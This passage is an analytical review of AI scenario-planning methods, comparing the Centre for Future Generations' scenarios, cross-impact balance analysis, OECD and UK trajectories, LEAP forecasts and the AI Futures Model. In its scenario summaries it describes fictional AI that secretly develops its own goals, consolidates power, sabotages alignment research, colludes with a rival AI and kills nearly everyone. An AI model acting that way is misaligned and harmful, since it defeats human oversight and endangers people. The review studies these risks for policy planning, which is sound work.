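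The four rules cut the list by a factor of about 2.4. Through discussion, the Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into ten clusters, cutting the list by a further factor of 21. The team asked which states of the world any set of scenarios had to include. One was an escalating contest between the US and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. They then asked whether changing another factor, such as the availability of open-weight models, would matter enough for policy to justify a separate scenario. From the start, they had expected that readers could take in about ten scenarios at most.

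### Three reasons to exclude a future

The Centre says it discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Readers cannot tell which reason explains why a particular combination is missing from the published set, and the three reasons have very different consequences for planning. An inconsistent combination needs no plan, an implausible one may still deserve a small precaution, and one dismissed as irrelevant may be quite likely.

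Ruling out contradictions and implausible futures would have left 336 combinations. The Centre removed a further 126 because it thought them less useful to policymakers. For example, it dropped futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and nobody does large-scale harm with it. It says it did so because it considered misuse more important for policy and did not want too many scenarios, and that this was not a judgement about likelihood. Dropping these futures seems like a mistake for a set meant to test policies. A government considering a ban on such models needs to know what it would lose if they turned out to be harmless, and that loss would be largest in the futures the Centre dropped. One of the published endings includes harmless open models, but they are mostly older or smaller.

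Judgements about which combinations are implausible can also be disputed. In its review of current trends, the Centre for Future Generations argues that governments will not take over AI companies if progress slows, because they will feel too little urgency. But governments might start racing before anyone has automated research, because they expect it. In the Centre's own Arms Race scenario, the state gets involved before the leap in automation, which comes from a state-backed training run in 2027. Yes-or-no factors don't show when events happen, so they can hide cases where a rule holds at the end of a scenario but fails partway through.

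Ritchey advises planners to record the reason for every exclusion as they make it, and to judge what is possible separately from what is desirable or practical. He also lets them mark a pair as possible but unlikely instead of deleting it. The Centre could have marked the harmless open-weight futures this way and let readers decide whether they mattered.

### The published scenarios

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on drafts, and the Centre excluded people who worked directly for AI companies. The team had assumed that a state-backed race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has an ending for each outcome. The release of strong Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek led the team to revise another ending.

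The final set has five scenarios with two endings each:

- Plateau: AI runs into technical limits. It either settles into cheap, useful products (A Bright Winter) or fuels a wave of cybercrime (Decentralised Mayhem).
- Big AI: a few companies dominate. Their agents drive economic growth (The Agent Economy), or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge (Silicon Blackmail).
- Diplomacy: a serious AI incident slows development. Progress then continues under control (Licensed Utopia), or competition starts it up again (Unstable Pause).
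- Arms Race: the US and China compete through state-backed projects, ending in a war over Taiwan (Hot War) or a lasting standoff (Multipolar World).
- Take-off: AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The endings are The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control.

Two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also wrote AI 2027. Agreement between the two projects that automated research could lead to a fast takeoff would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

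The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about every path. Its public summary, *The future of AI*, says the Centre chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought and to differ from one another. Two of the ten endings follow a takeoff, but that does not mean a takeoff has a 20% chance.

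### The missing sudden takeoff

One of the 25 factors was "discontinuous take-off", which the Centre defined as a leading developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre classed it as an upstream factor that "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment", and left it out of the nine. Other researchers have given takeoff speed a bigger role. Sarma and colleagues report that AI scenarios typically separate a slow, continuous takeoff from a fast, discontinuous one, and Kilian and colleagues kept takeoff speed as one of their 14 factors.

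The Centre left out upstream factors to avoid counting the same thing twice, which is sensible. The alignment factor would be enough if a sudden takeoff mattered only because it made misalignment more likely, but a takeoff of less than a month would also affect several of the other nine factors. It could turn a lead of a few weeks into an unbeatable one. It would be over before 20 governments could negotiate an agreement, and companies would have tested their guardrails on much weaker models. Without a factor for takeoff, the list doesn't explain why all these changes might happen together.

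The omission also means that the nine factors describe some futures identically even though they differ in ways that matter for policy. Suppose nobody knows how to align very capable AI. If AI then takes ten years to go from half-automated research to superintelligence, governments can fund more alignment research along the way, but if it takes three weeks, only the preparations they have already made will help.

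Putting the factor back would not have added much work. It would double the full list to 1,024 combinations, but a sudden takeoff requires automated research, which only 168 of the 210 remaining combinations include. Allowing each of those 168 to happen with or without a sudden takeoff would raise the total from 210 to 378, which the Centre would then have had to group into about ten clusters.

The scenarios include some capability jumps. A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem diverge when a company finishes a huge training run, which brings only modest gains in one scenario and a clear jump in reliability in the other. The jump is the branch point between them, although it is not one of the nine factors.

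The Take-off scenario reaches superintelligence surprisingly smoothly. The Centre projected AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. In Take-off the score rises by 0.2 to 0.25 a year through 2028, then by about 0.1 more when superintelligence arrives. The test is near its ceiling by then, so it could not show a large jump, but training compute also follows a steady path at that point. The Centre assumes that compute initially grows 3.5 times a year in Take-off and 2.5 times in Plateau, and that both rates then slow. It notes one departure from this path in Take-off, which results from the takeoff and so gives no warning of it. In the Loss of Control ending, compute grows faster than the trend in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate their power.

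### Cross-impact balance analysis

Morphological analysis removes futures whose parts cannot exist together. Many of the remaining futures would not last, because some of their parts would cause others to change. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance analysis to find the combinations that would last.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the procedure. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination, analysts total the scores that each possible state of every factor receives from the states in the combination. The combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than its current one. In symbols, the total for state *l* of factor *j* is θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), where zᵢ is the state of factor *i* in the combination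 and Cᵢⱼ holds the scores for the effect of *i* on *j*. Consistency requires θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every *j* and *l*.

The following table is an invented example with three factors: the pace of AI progress, relations between the US and China, and whether developers publish their strongest models. Each row shows how one state of a factor affects the states in the columns.

| | Slow | Fast | Cooperation | Race | Open | Closed |
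|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fast progress | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Cooperation | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Race | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Open models | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Closed models | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

Each score represents a causal claim. A race speeds up progress because governments fund it (+2). Cooperation includes limits on training, which slow progress (−2 for fast progress). Open models speed up progress a little because more researchers can build on them (+1).

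In a future with fast progress, cooperation and open models, fast progress gets −2 from cooperation and +1 from open models, for a total of −1. Slow progress gets +2 and −1, for a total of +1, so the other two factors favor slow progress. Cooperation and open models fail the test too, because fast progress gives a race +2 and cooperation −2, and closed models score +1 while open ones score −1. The three could occur together, but each is under pressure to change.

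With fast progress, a race and closed models, the totals are +1 for fast and −1 for slow progress, +2 for a race and −2 for cooperation, and +4 for closed and −4 for open models. This combination is consistent because each factor's outcome has the higher total. Of the eight combinations, the only other consistent one is slow progress, cooperation and open models. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five people influence one another's opinions, each can hold one of three opinions, and only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent.

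This test is stricter than asking whether two states can coexist, and it comes closer to testing plausibility because it is based on causes. The totals also make the reasoning visible, so a critic who thinks fast progress and cooperation could last together can see which scores would have to be different.

The same table can show what happens after a jump. Suppose the world has slow progress, cooperation and open models when a new training method suddenly makes progress fast. All three factors are now under pressure to change. If the factor under most pressure changes first, relations turn into a race, developers then close their models, and the world settles into the other consistent future. If all three factors respond at once, progress slows just as a race begins, then speeds up again just as relations recover, and the cycle repeats without end.

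Weimer-Jehle describes both ways of updating. They always produce the same list of consistent futures, but the same shock can lead to different futures depending on which is used. To use the method for jumps, planners would need to know whether governments react faster than companies, which the scores do not show.

### What the scores take from judgement

The arithmetic is exact, but people supply all its inputs. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists literature reviews, consultations with experts and experienced estimation as sources for the scores. Small changes to the scores can change which futures pass the test. For example, someone might replace the scores of −2 and +2 with zeros because they think a race does not speed up progress, since secrecy and duplicated work cancel out the extra money. The future with fast progress, a race and closed models then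 fails the test, and only the slow future remains.

Experts can often say that one effect is stronger than another, but adding up their scores also assumes that an effect of 2 is exactly twice an effect of 1. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) points out that the scores do not formally support this assumption, and that stretching the scale unevenly could change which scenarios are consistent. It describes consistent scenarios as the product of one panel's collective judgement. The same limitation applies to simulated panels. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI in place of human experts, and tests the results by varying the scores at random. This can show whether a scenario survives small errors in the scores, but not whether the panel has reversed cause and effect or overlooked a factor.

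Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, extends the method to include temporary shocks and uncertain scores, but warns against reading the results as validated predictions. Ross calls such a model "structured expert judgement stepped through time". It is still useful because experts must write down their judgements, and others can then test which ones most affect the result. The Centre for Future Generations could have used it to justify keeping its ten clusters and dropping others. It would not have restored the sudden takeoff, though, because the method can only score factors that someone has put in the table.

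Consistency is also different from probability. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a poor basis for assessing risk, where estimates should err on the high side. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the world spends a year with fast progress, cooperation and open models, and that this year would be especially dangerous. An analyst who discards that combination as inconsistent will count its danger as zero. Much of the danger from a jump in AI capability could fall in such a period, before governments and companies have adjusted.

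## Scenarios defined by the pace of AI progress

Planners can keep a set of scenarios small by building it around whether AI will keep improving at its present pace. They choose a year, describe what AI could do by then if progress slowed, continued or sped up, and work out the consequences. In 2026, the OECD and the UK government each published a set of this kind for 2030. The design is easy to explain, but it only works if readers agree on what the present pace is and what would count as keeping it up.

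### The OECD's four classes

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of future, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score the most capable AI in each class on nine OECD indicators from 1 to 5, where 5 roughly equals human ability. They also extrapolate the time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. In the table, the starting scores describe AI in late 2024 and the starting time horizon comes from 2025.

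| | Start | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
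| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software time horizon | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

If progress stalls, AI in 2030 still needs detailed instructions and loses track of long tasks. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. If progress continues at its current pace, AI can carry out a month-long software project from general directions. If progress accelerates, AI matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work and can revise its own long-term plans, although robots still lag behind people in most jobs.

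The time horizons are longer than they look because Hobbs and colleagues use 24-hour days, counting a month as 43,830 minutes. Their 24 days is therefore about 580 hours of work, or more than three months in a full-time job.

They give each class its own causes and a historical precedent:

- Stalls: Larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains, or developers run short of money, data or computing power. Nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Airliners got much faster from 1930 to 1960, then leveled off at about 500 knots.
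- Slows: Researchers have already found the easiest improvements, so each further gain costs more, and investors who see lower returns spend less. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in this way after the 1960s.
- Continues: Companies keep scaling up training, and new methods arrive about as often as they did over the past decade. The precedent is Moore's law, under which chips doubled in computing power roughly every two years for five decades.
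- Accelerates: Scaling continues, researchers make further breakthroughs, and AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. New techniques made the cost of DNA sequencing fall faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

The paper also gives evidence for and against each class. Training compute could probably keep growing at its present rate until about 2030, when electricity supplies would start to limit it. This supports the view that progress will continue, because it would allow training runs 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A purely technical stall would require both scaling and new methods to stop working, but from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months.

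Trials of whether AI speeds up programmers had mixed results. At Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had sped them up. These trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to judge which classes were plausible, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. The capabilities that the interviewed experts expected by 2030 roughly matched the "slows" and "continues" levels. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but only some included acceleration, and only some included a stall. The paper concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four classes. They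 count as plausible and not merely possible because each also has a cause that could produce it.

The four main scenarios assume that AI's different abilities will keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants drop that assumption. In Forgetful AI, for example, progress continues in most areas, but AI cannot reliably remember what it learns after training, which also limits its social skills and problem solving. In Digital-Only AI, robots hardly improve. A government could plan for the effects of Digital-Only AI on office jobs much as it would under the main scenario, but it would need a different plan for elderly care.

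### The UK government's three trajectories

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and if it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. None of the trajectories includes a stall, since even the lowest capability score describes AI that is substantially more capable than in 2026.

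Capability is one of six uncertainties, and the other five distinguish scenarios that share a trajectory. The table gives the scores from the scenario descriptions. A high access score means many companies compete and anyone can use leading models. A high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
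|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI spreads slowly and defenses against misuse mostly keep up. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Businesses adopt them cheaply, and criminals use them for cyberattacks.

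Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair, because AI has the same abilities in both but the economic results are nearly opposite. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, AI agents carry out whole projects, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Comparing them lets officials see how much the economic results depend on competition and adoption.

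Take-Off is not paired with another scenario in this way. Its AI has secretly developed goals of its own, and the US and China are in an arms race, so officials who use the scenario cannot separate the effects of very capable AI from those of badly controlled AI. GO-Science gives a reason to expect the two together, since safety measures tend to lag further behind when capability improves quickly. But a second take-off scenario with good security would have let officials test whether fast progress causes trouble even when the technology works as intended.

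GO-Science wrote its earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office used the combination method to cut 32 futures to 13, from which experts voted for five. It did not organize them by the pace of AI progress. The five scenarios had capability scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1. In one of the two that scored 5, anyone could obtain powerful but unpredictable models, while in the other a few companies controlled the technology and safety scored 4 out of 5.

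In 2026 GO-Science merged those two into Take-Off, with a security score of 1. It also added a more hopeful future, Augmented Growth, after deliberately leaving out mostly favorable scenarios the first time. The new set is therefore better than the old one for comparing futures in the middle of the range, but worse for comparing those at the top. The capability scores in the two sets are not directly comparable, because the new scale starts from the AI of 2026.

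### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress

Neither the OECD nor the UK government gives probabilities, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects them from its members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both the first wave in the summer of 2025 and the eighth in April and May 2026.

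LEAP describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the first results, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

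But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) points out, the survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 25% chance that everyone will and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both answer 25%, although the first is sure that most of the panel won't call progress rapid. A later version of the summary, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, correctly describes the figures as expected shares of panelists.

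According to the same critique, even LEAP's slow scenario requires considerable progress. Panelists choose the closest description, so they would presumably count a complete stall as "slow" too. LEAP's 28% for "slow" therefore covers futures that the OECD divides between two classes.

An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

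In the eighth wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. On the OECD's assumptions, it would happen in 2028 if progress continues and in 2029 if progress slows, so the superforecasters were close to the first scenario and the experts expected slightly slower progress than the second. Over nine months, though, both groups raised their forecasts of how important AI will be in 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

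In its ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel used its progress scenarios to forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The median expert also expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

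These forecasts are more useful to a government than the statement that both kinds of progress are plausible, because they estimate how much the difference between them matters. They do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because a world with rapid progress probably also has more investment and fiercer competition, which could cause harm in other ways. Estimating the effect of a slowdown would require forecasts that depend on a policy choice, as Sarma and colleagues recommend.

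### Three meanings of "continues"

Continued AI progress could mean that AI improves by the same amount each year, keeps doubling at the same rate, or keeps speeding up as it has before. The OECD's software figures show how much these differ. They start from a time horizon of 137 minutes, which has been doubling every seven months, and the table extends this from late 2025 to mid-2030.

| What stays the same | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
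|---|---|
| Hours added each year | About 10 hours |
| Doubling time of seven months | About 580 hours |
| Each doubling 10% faster than the last | About 90,000 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues use the second meaning for "continues" and the third for "accelerates". In their "slows" class, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, but AI still reaches two full days of work by 2030, several times more than it would by adding the same number of hours each year. AI gains roughly 4 hours in the first year, 8 in the second and 12 in the third, so progress measured in hours speeds up even in this class.

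The third row comes to about 45 years of full-time work, and the extrapolation breaks down soon afterward. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop their extrapolation at one month and call the 10% relatively arbitrary. The AI they describe under "accelerates" would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% shorter than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% shorter, and still in 2037 with no acceleration. The label therefore depends on the choice of 2030 as well as on how AI develops.

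Forecasters also disagree about the current trend. GO-Science reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months, yet the same report gives the doubling time as about seven months. Starting from 12 hours, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every three. The 12-hour figure also exceeded the OECD's ceiling for a stall in the month the OECD's paper came out.

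In GO-Science's "continued" trajectory, AI completes tasks of a month or longer by 2030, which looks slow compared with either trend. The slower pace can be defended because the time horizon measures 50% success on tidy software tasks, while GO-Science is describing AI that people can trust with ordinary, messier work. But then "continued" rests on a judgment about how far success on tests will carry over to workplaces, rather than on a measured trend, and people who agree on all the data could disagree about that judgment.

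METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, defines acceleration as effective compute growing three times as fast as before. Researchers have to estimate part of effective compute because they cannot measure gains in algorithms directly. But the definition specifies a quantity and a threshold, so forecasters at least know what they are disagreeing about. It also avoids the ceilings that limit the OECD's measures. In the OECD's extrapolation, AI's time horizon for using a computer exceeds a month in both the "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios, so that measure cannot distinguish between them.

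### Different causes of the same slowdown

In both of the UK's slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028 and AI ends up with the same capability score. Limited compute, flaws in the design of current models and a shortage of specialized data cause the slowdown in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A government would need to respond differently to each. If the problem is chips, progress could resume as soon as factories reopen, so officials should watch shipments. More chips will not help much with flaws in the models' design, but a single discovery could end that slowdown with little warning. In its outlook for Slow Burn, GO-Science notes that institutions used to slow progress might be caught off guard by a breakthrough in the 2030s.

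The OECD's stall scenario combines causes that differ even more. A stall could come from technical limits, an investment crash, public opposition or deliberate policy. After a crash, researchers would still know how to build better AI and could do so when funding returned. After a technical failure, they would not know how to improve AI even with funding. A policy that stopped progress in some countries might not stop it in others. All of these causes produce the same indicator scores for 2030, but they imply different forecasts for 2031.

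Defining a scenario by a single speed also leaves out how the pace changes along the way. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. AI might reach the same level by the end of 2030 as it would with steady progress, but governments would have had far less time to prepare for the first big changes. Similarly, anyone who looked only at the end date could mistake a sudden jump followed by a quiet period for the "continues" scenario.

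Pace can still serve as the main axis, because for many decisions, such as how many people to retrain, the level of AI in 2030 matters more than the reason for it. But planners who want early warning need to record causes separately, because they will see the causes before they see the level. LEAP has partly done this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of questions about one cause, AI speeding up its own development.

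### Whether to attach probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave probabilities out because the uncertainties are too large to assign them accurately, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. GO-Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Numerical forecasts could also look more precise than they are, and they can go out of date quickly. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a model had already scored 3.1 hours.

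There is also a technical objection, which seems stronger to me than it is; the scenarios overlap.

GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, and the OECD's classes do not cover every case, so probabilities assigned to either set would not have to add up to 100%. The UK scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new about AI before 2030. GO-Science itself called that assumption implausible in its 2025 report, so a probability for any of these scenarios would describe a future that GO-Science does not expect.

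These are good reasons not to assign a probability to a whole story, but they do not apply to a simple range of outcomes. Forecasters could divide AI's possible abilities in 2030 into bands that do not overlap, separated by measurable boundaries, and assign a probability to each. The probabilities would add up to 100%, and people could check the forecasts afterward. If forecasters were very uncertain, they would give several bands similar probabilities.

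Scenario reports that omit numerical probabilities can still contain judgments of likelihood. The OECD's experts mostly expected AI at the "slows" or "continues" level, but the paper's executive summary says only that all four classes are plausible and that the experts agreed. A minister who reads only the summary could easily consider a stall as likely as continued progress. GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios.

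When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It may have been right, since those three put the most pressure on a health system. But because it dropped both slow scenarios, the department has not tested what happens if it plans around AI that arrives late. Even a rough probability for slow progress would have let its officials judge whether that test was worth the effort.

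## From trend lines to causal models of AI progress

The OECD's scenario of continued progress extends the time horizon curve to 2030. The time horizon grew because AI companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and found better ways to train models. If chip purchases slow down in 2029, officials can't work out the effect on the time horizon from the curve alone. To estimate it, they need to know roughly how much each cause contributed to the growth.

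Revenue forecasts show the limits of extrapolating a trend without modeling its causes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight because AI could in principle do almost any job. But every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually leveled off, and the extrapolation doesn't specify what AI would have to do before customers paid that much for it.

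Even so, AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line on a graph as a great starting point for a forecast. The group begins with METR's time horizon trend and asks what could bend it. Shortages could bend it downward. It could bend upward if AI speeds up AI research, or if long tasks become easier to master once AI has learned general skills such as planning.

A forecaster also has to choose an end point for the trend line, and older forecasts used the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added AI that automates AI research, which moved the date up to 2040, and newer data on compute and algorithms move it to the late 2020s or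 early 2030s. The AI Futures Project kept much of Davidson's structure but replaced the comparison with the brain with tests of what AI can do.

### The chain in the AI Futures Model

The model, which the group released in December 2025, follows the leading AI company through six steps:

1. Engineers, researchers and AI systems use the company's chips to run experiments. The number of experiments, adjusted for their quality, is the company's research effort.
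2. Research effort adds up over time and makes the software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort than the last.
3. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
4. More effective compute makes AI better at coding, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone.
5. AI also gets better at research taste, which means choosing experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the company's best researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers.
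6. AI keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent. In the model, that means it is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Better coding and better research taste both increase research effort, so the last three steps feed back into the first. The gains from coding are limited because a company with unlimited coding would still have a fixed number of chips for experiments. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding speeds up research in the model by at most about 15 times. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so the fastest takeoffs depend mostly on taste.

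Whether taste alone can drive an accelerating takeoff depends on how fast taste improves and how much research each software gain requires. Suppose that each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^m, and that the company must multiply its accumulated research by 10^β to achieve such a gain. Each tenfold gain then takes 10^(β−m) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, a small difference in m can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Each gain takes 79% as long as the last if m is 1.1, but 26% longer if m is 0.9.

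Using Lifland's median estimates, the AI Futures Project found that each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of its simulations, though, the doublings got shorter. The full model also includes growing chip supplies and better coding, and 26% of Lifland's simulations went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. (A 2026 revision made very fast takeoffs less likely by counting the time it takes to train new models.)

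### Which links have data behind them

The group says that it has empirical data for only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The table separates the data-based parameters from the guesses for each link.

| Link | Data | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute and staff | Recent spending and hiring | When growth will slow |
| Research effort to software efficiency | Progress since the early 2010s | How far a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back |
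| Effective compute to time horizon | METR's test results | Whether later doublings are easier |
| Time horizon to Automated Coder | Almost none | How long a horizon AI needs to replace engineers |
| Effective compute to research taste | Surveys on how much researchers differ, and AI's past speed in other skills | Whether taste will improve in the same way |
| Research ability to general superintelligence | Almost none | A very rough conversion |

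The link from time horizon to coding automation is the weakest one before takeoff. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) separately estimated the time horizon required in *Timelines Forecast*, the first version of this part of the model. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, a stronger version of the Automated Coder. With it, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Jurkovic thought this would take a time horizon of 1.5 months at 80% reliability. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure for METR's tasks because they are tidier.

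The two medians differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. Both forecasters accept the same data and the same trend of one doubling every 4.5 months, but at that rate their forecasts are more than two years apart.

The group runs the model many times to get a range of dates, each time drawing the parameters from ranges that its forecasters chose. The resulting range reflects their uncertainty about the parameters but not the chance that the model lacks an important cause, such as a shortage of training data, so forecasters have to adjust for that using their own judgment. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of not reaching it before 2085.

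### How AI 2027 used its forecasts

AI 2027 describes one fast path along this chain. It begins in mid-2025 with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI gets steadily better at coding. By early 2026, software progress is 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would be with people alone. A year later, the AI has almost automated coding, and China steals the model, which puts China only a few months behind. During the rest of 2027, OpenBrain's AI takes over research, improves itself and becomes superintelligent. Its goals drift from those its makers intended, and staff notice that it seems to be sabotaging alignment research. After someone resigns and leaks the warning signs to the press, a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

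In one ending, the company keeps racing, and the AI gives its successors its own goals. Robots start building more robots in 2028, and governments on both sides come to depend on AI for everything. The American and Chinese systems, neither of which has the goals its makers wanted, agree on what looks like a peace treaty. The two systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. The resulting American AI has the intended goals, and it strikes a similar deal with a Chinese AI that does not.

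By Lifland's account to AXRP in August 2026, the scenario was only partly based on its supplementary forecasts of compute, AI goals, timelines and takeoff, though many readers assumed that the team had calculated the story from them. The team finished most of the compute forecast early and put its numbers straight into the story, where they were easy to adjust. The goals forecast also came first. The takeoff forecast helped to set the spacing between coding automation, research automation and superintelligence. Otherwise, the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained reasoning the team had already done, and they came when the story's dates were already hard to change.

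Kokotajlo's original median of 2027 was based on judgment. In 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks that required it to notice its mistakes and change its approach. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough to make AI good at them. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still be below the top score after 2027 if the trend continued. METR published its time horizons later, and Kokotajlo's team then built their timelines model on them.

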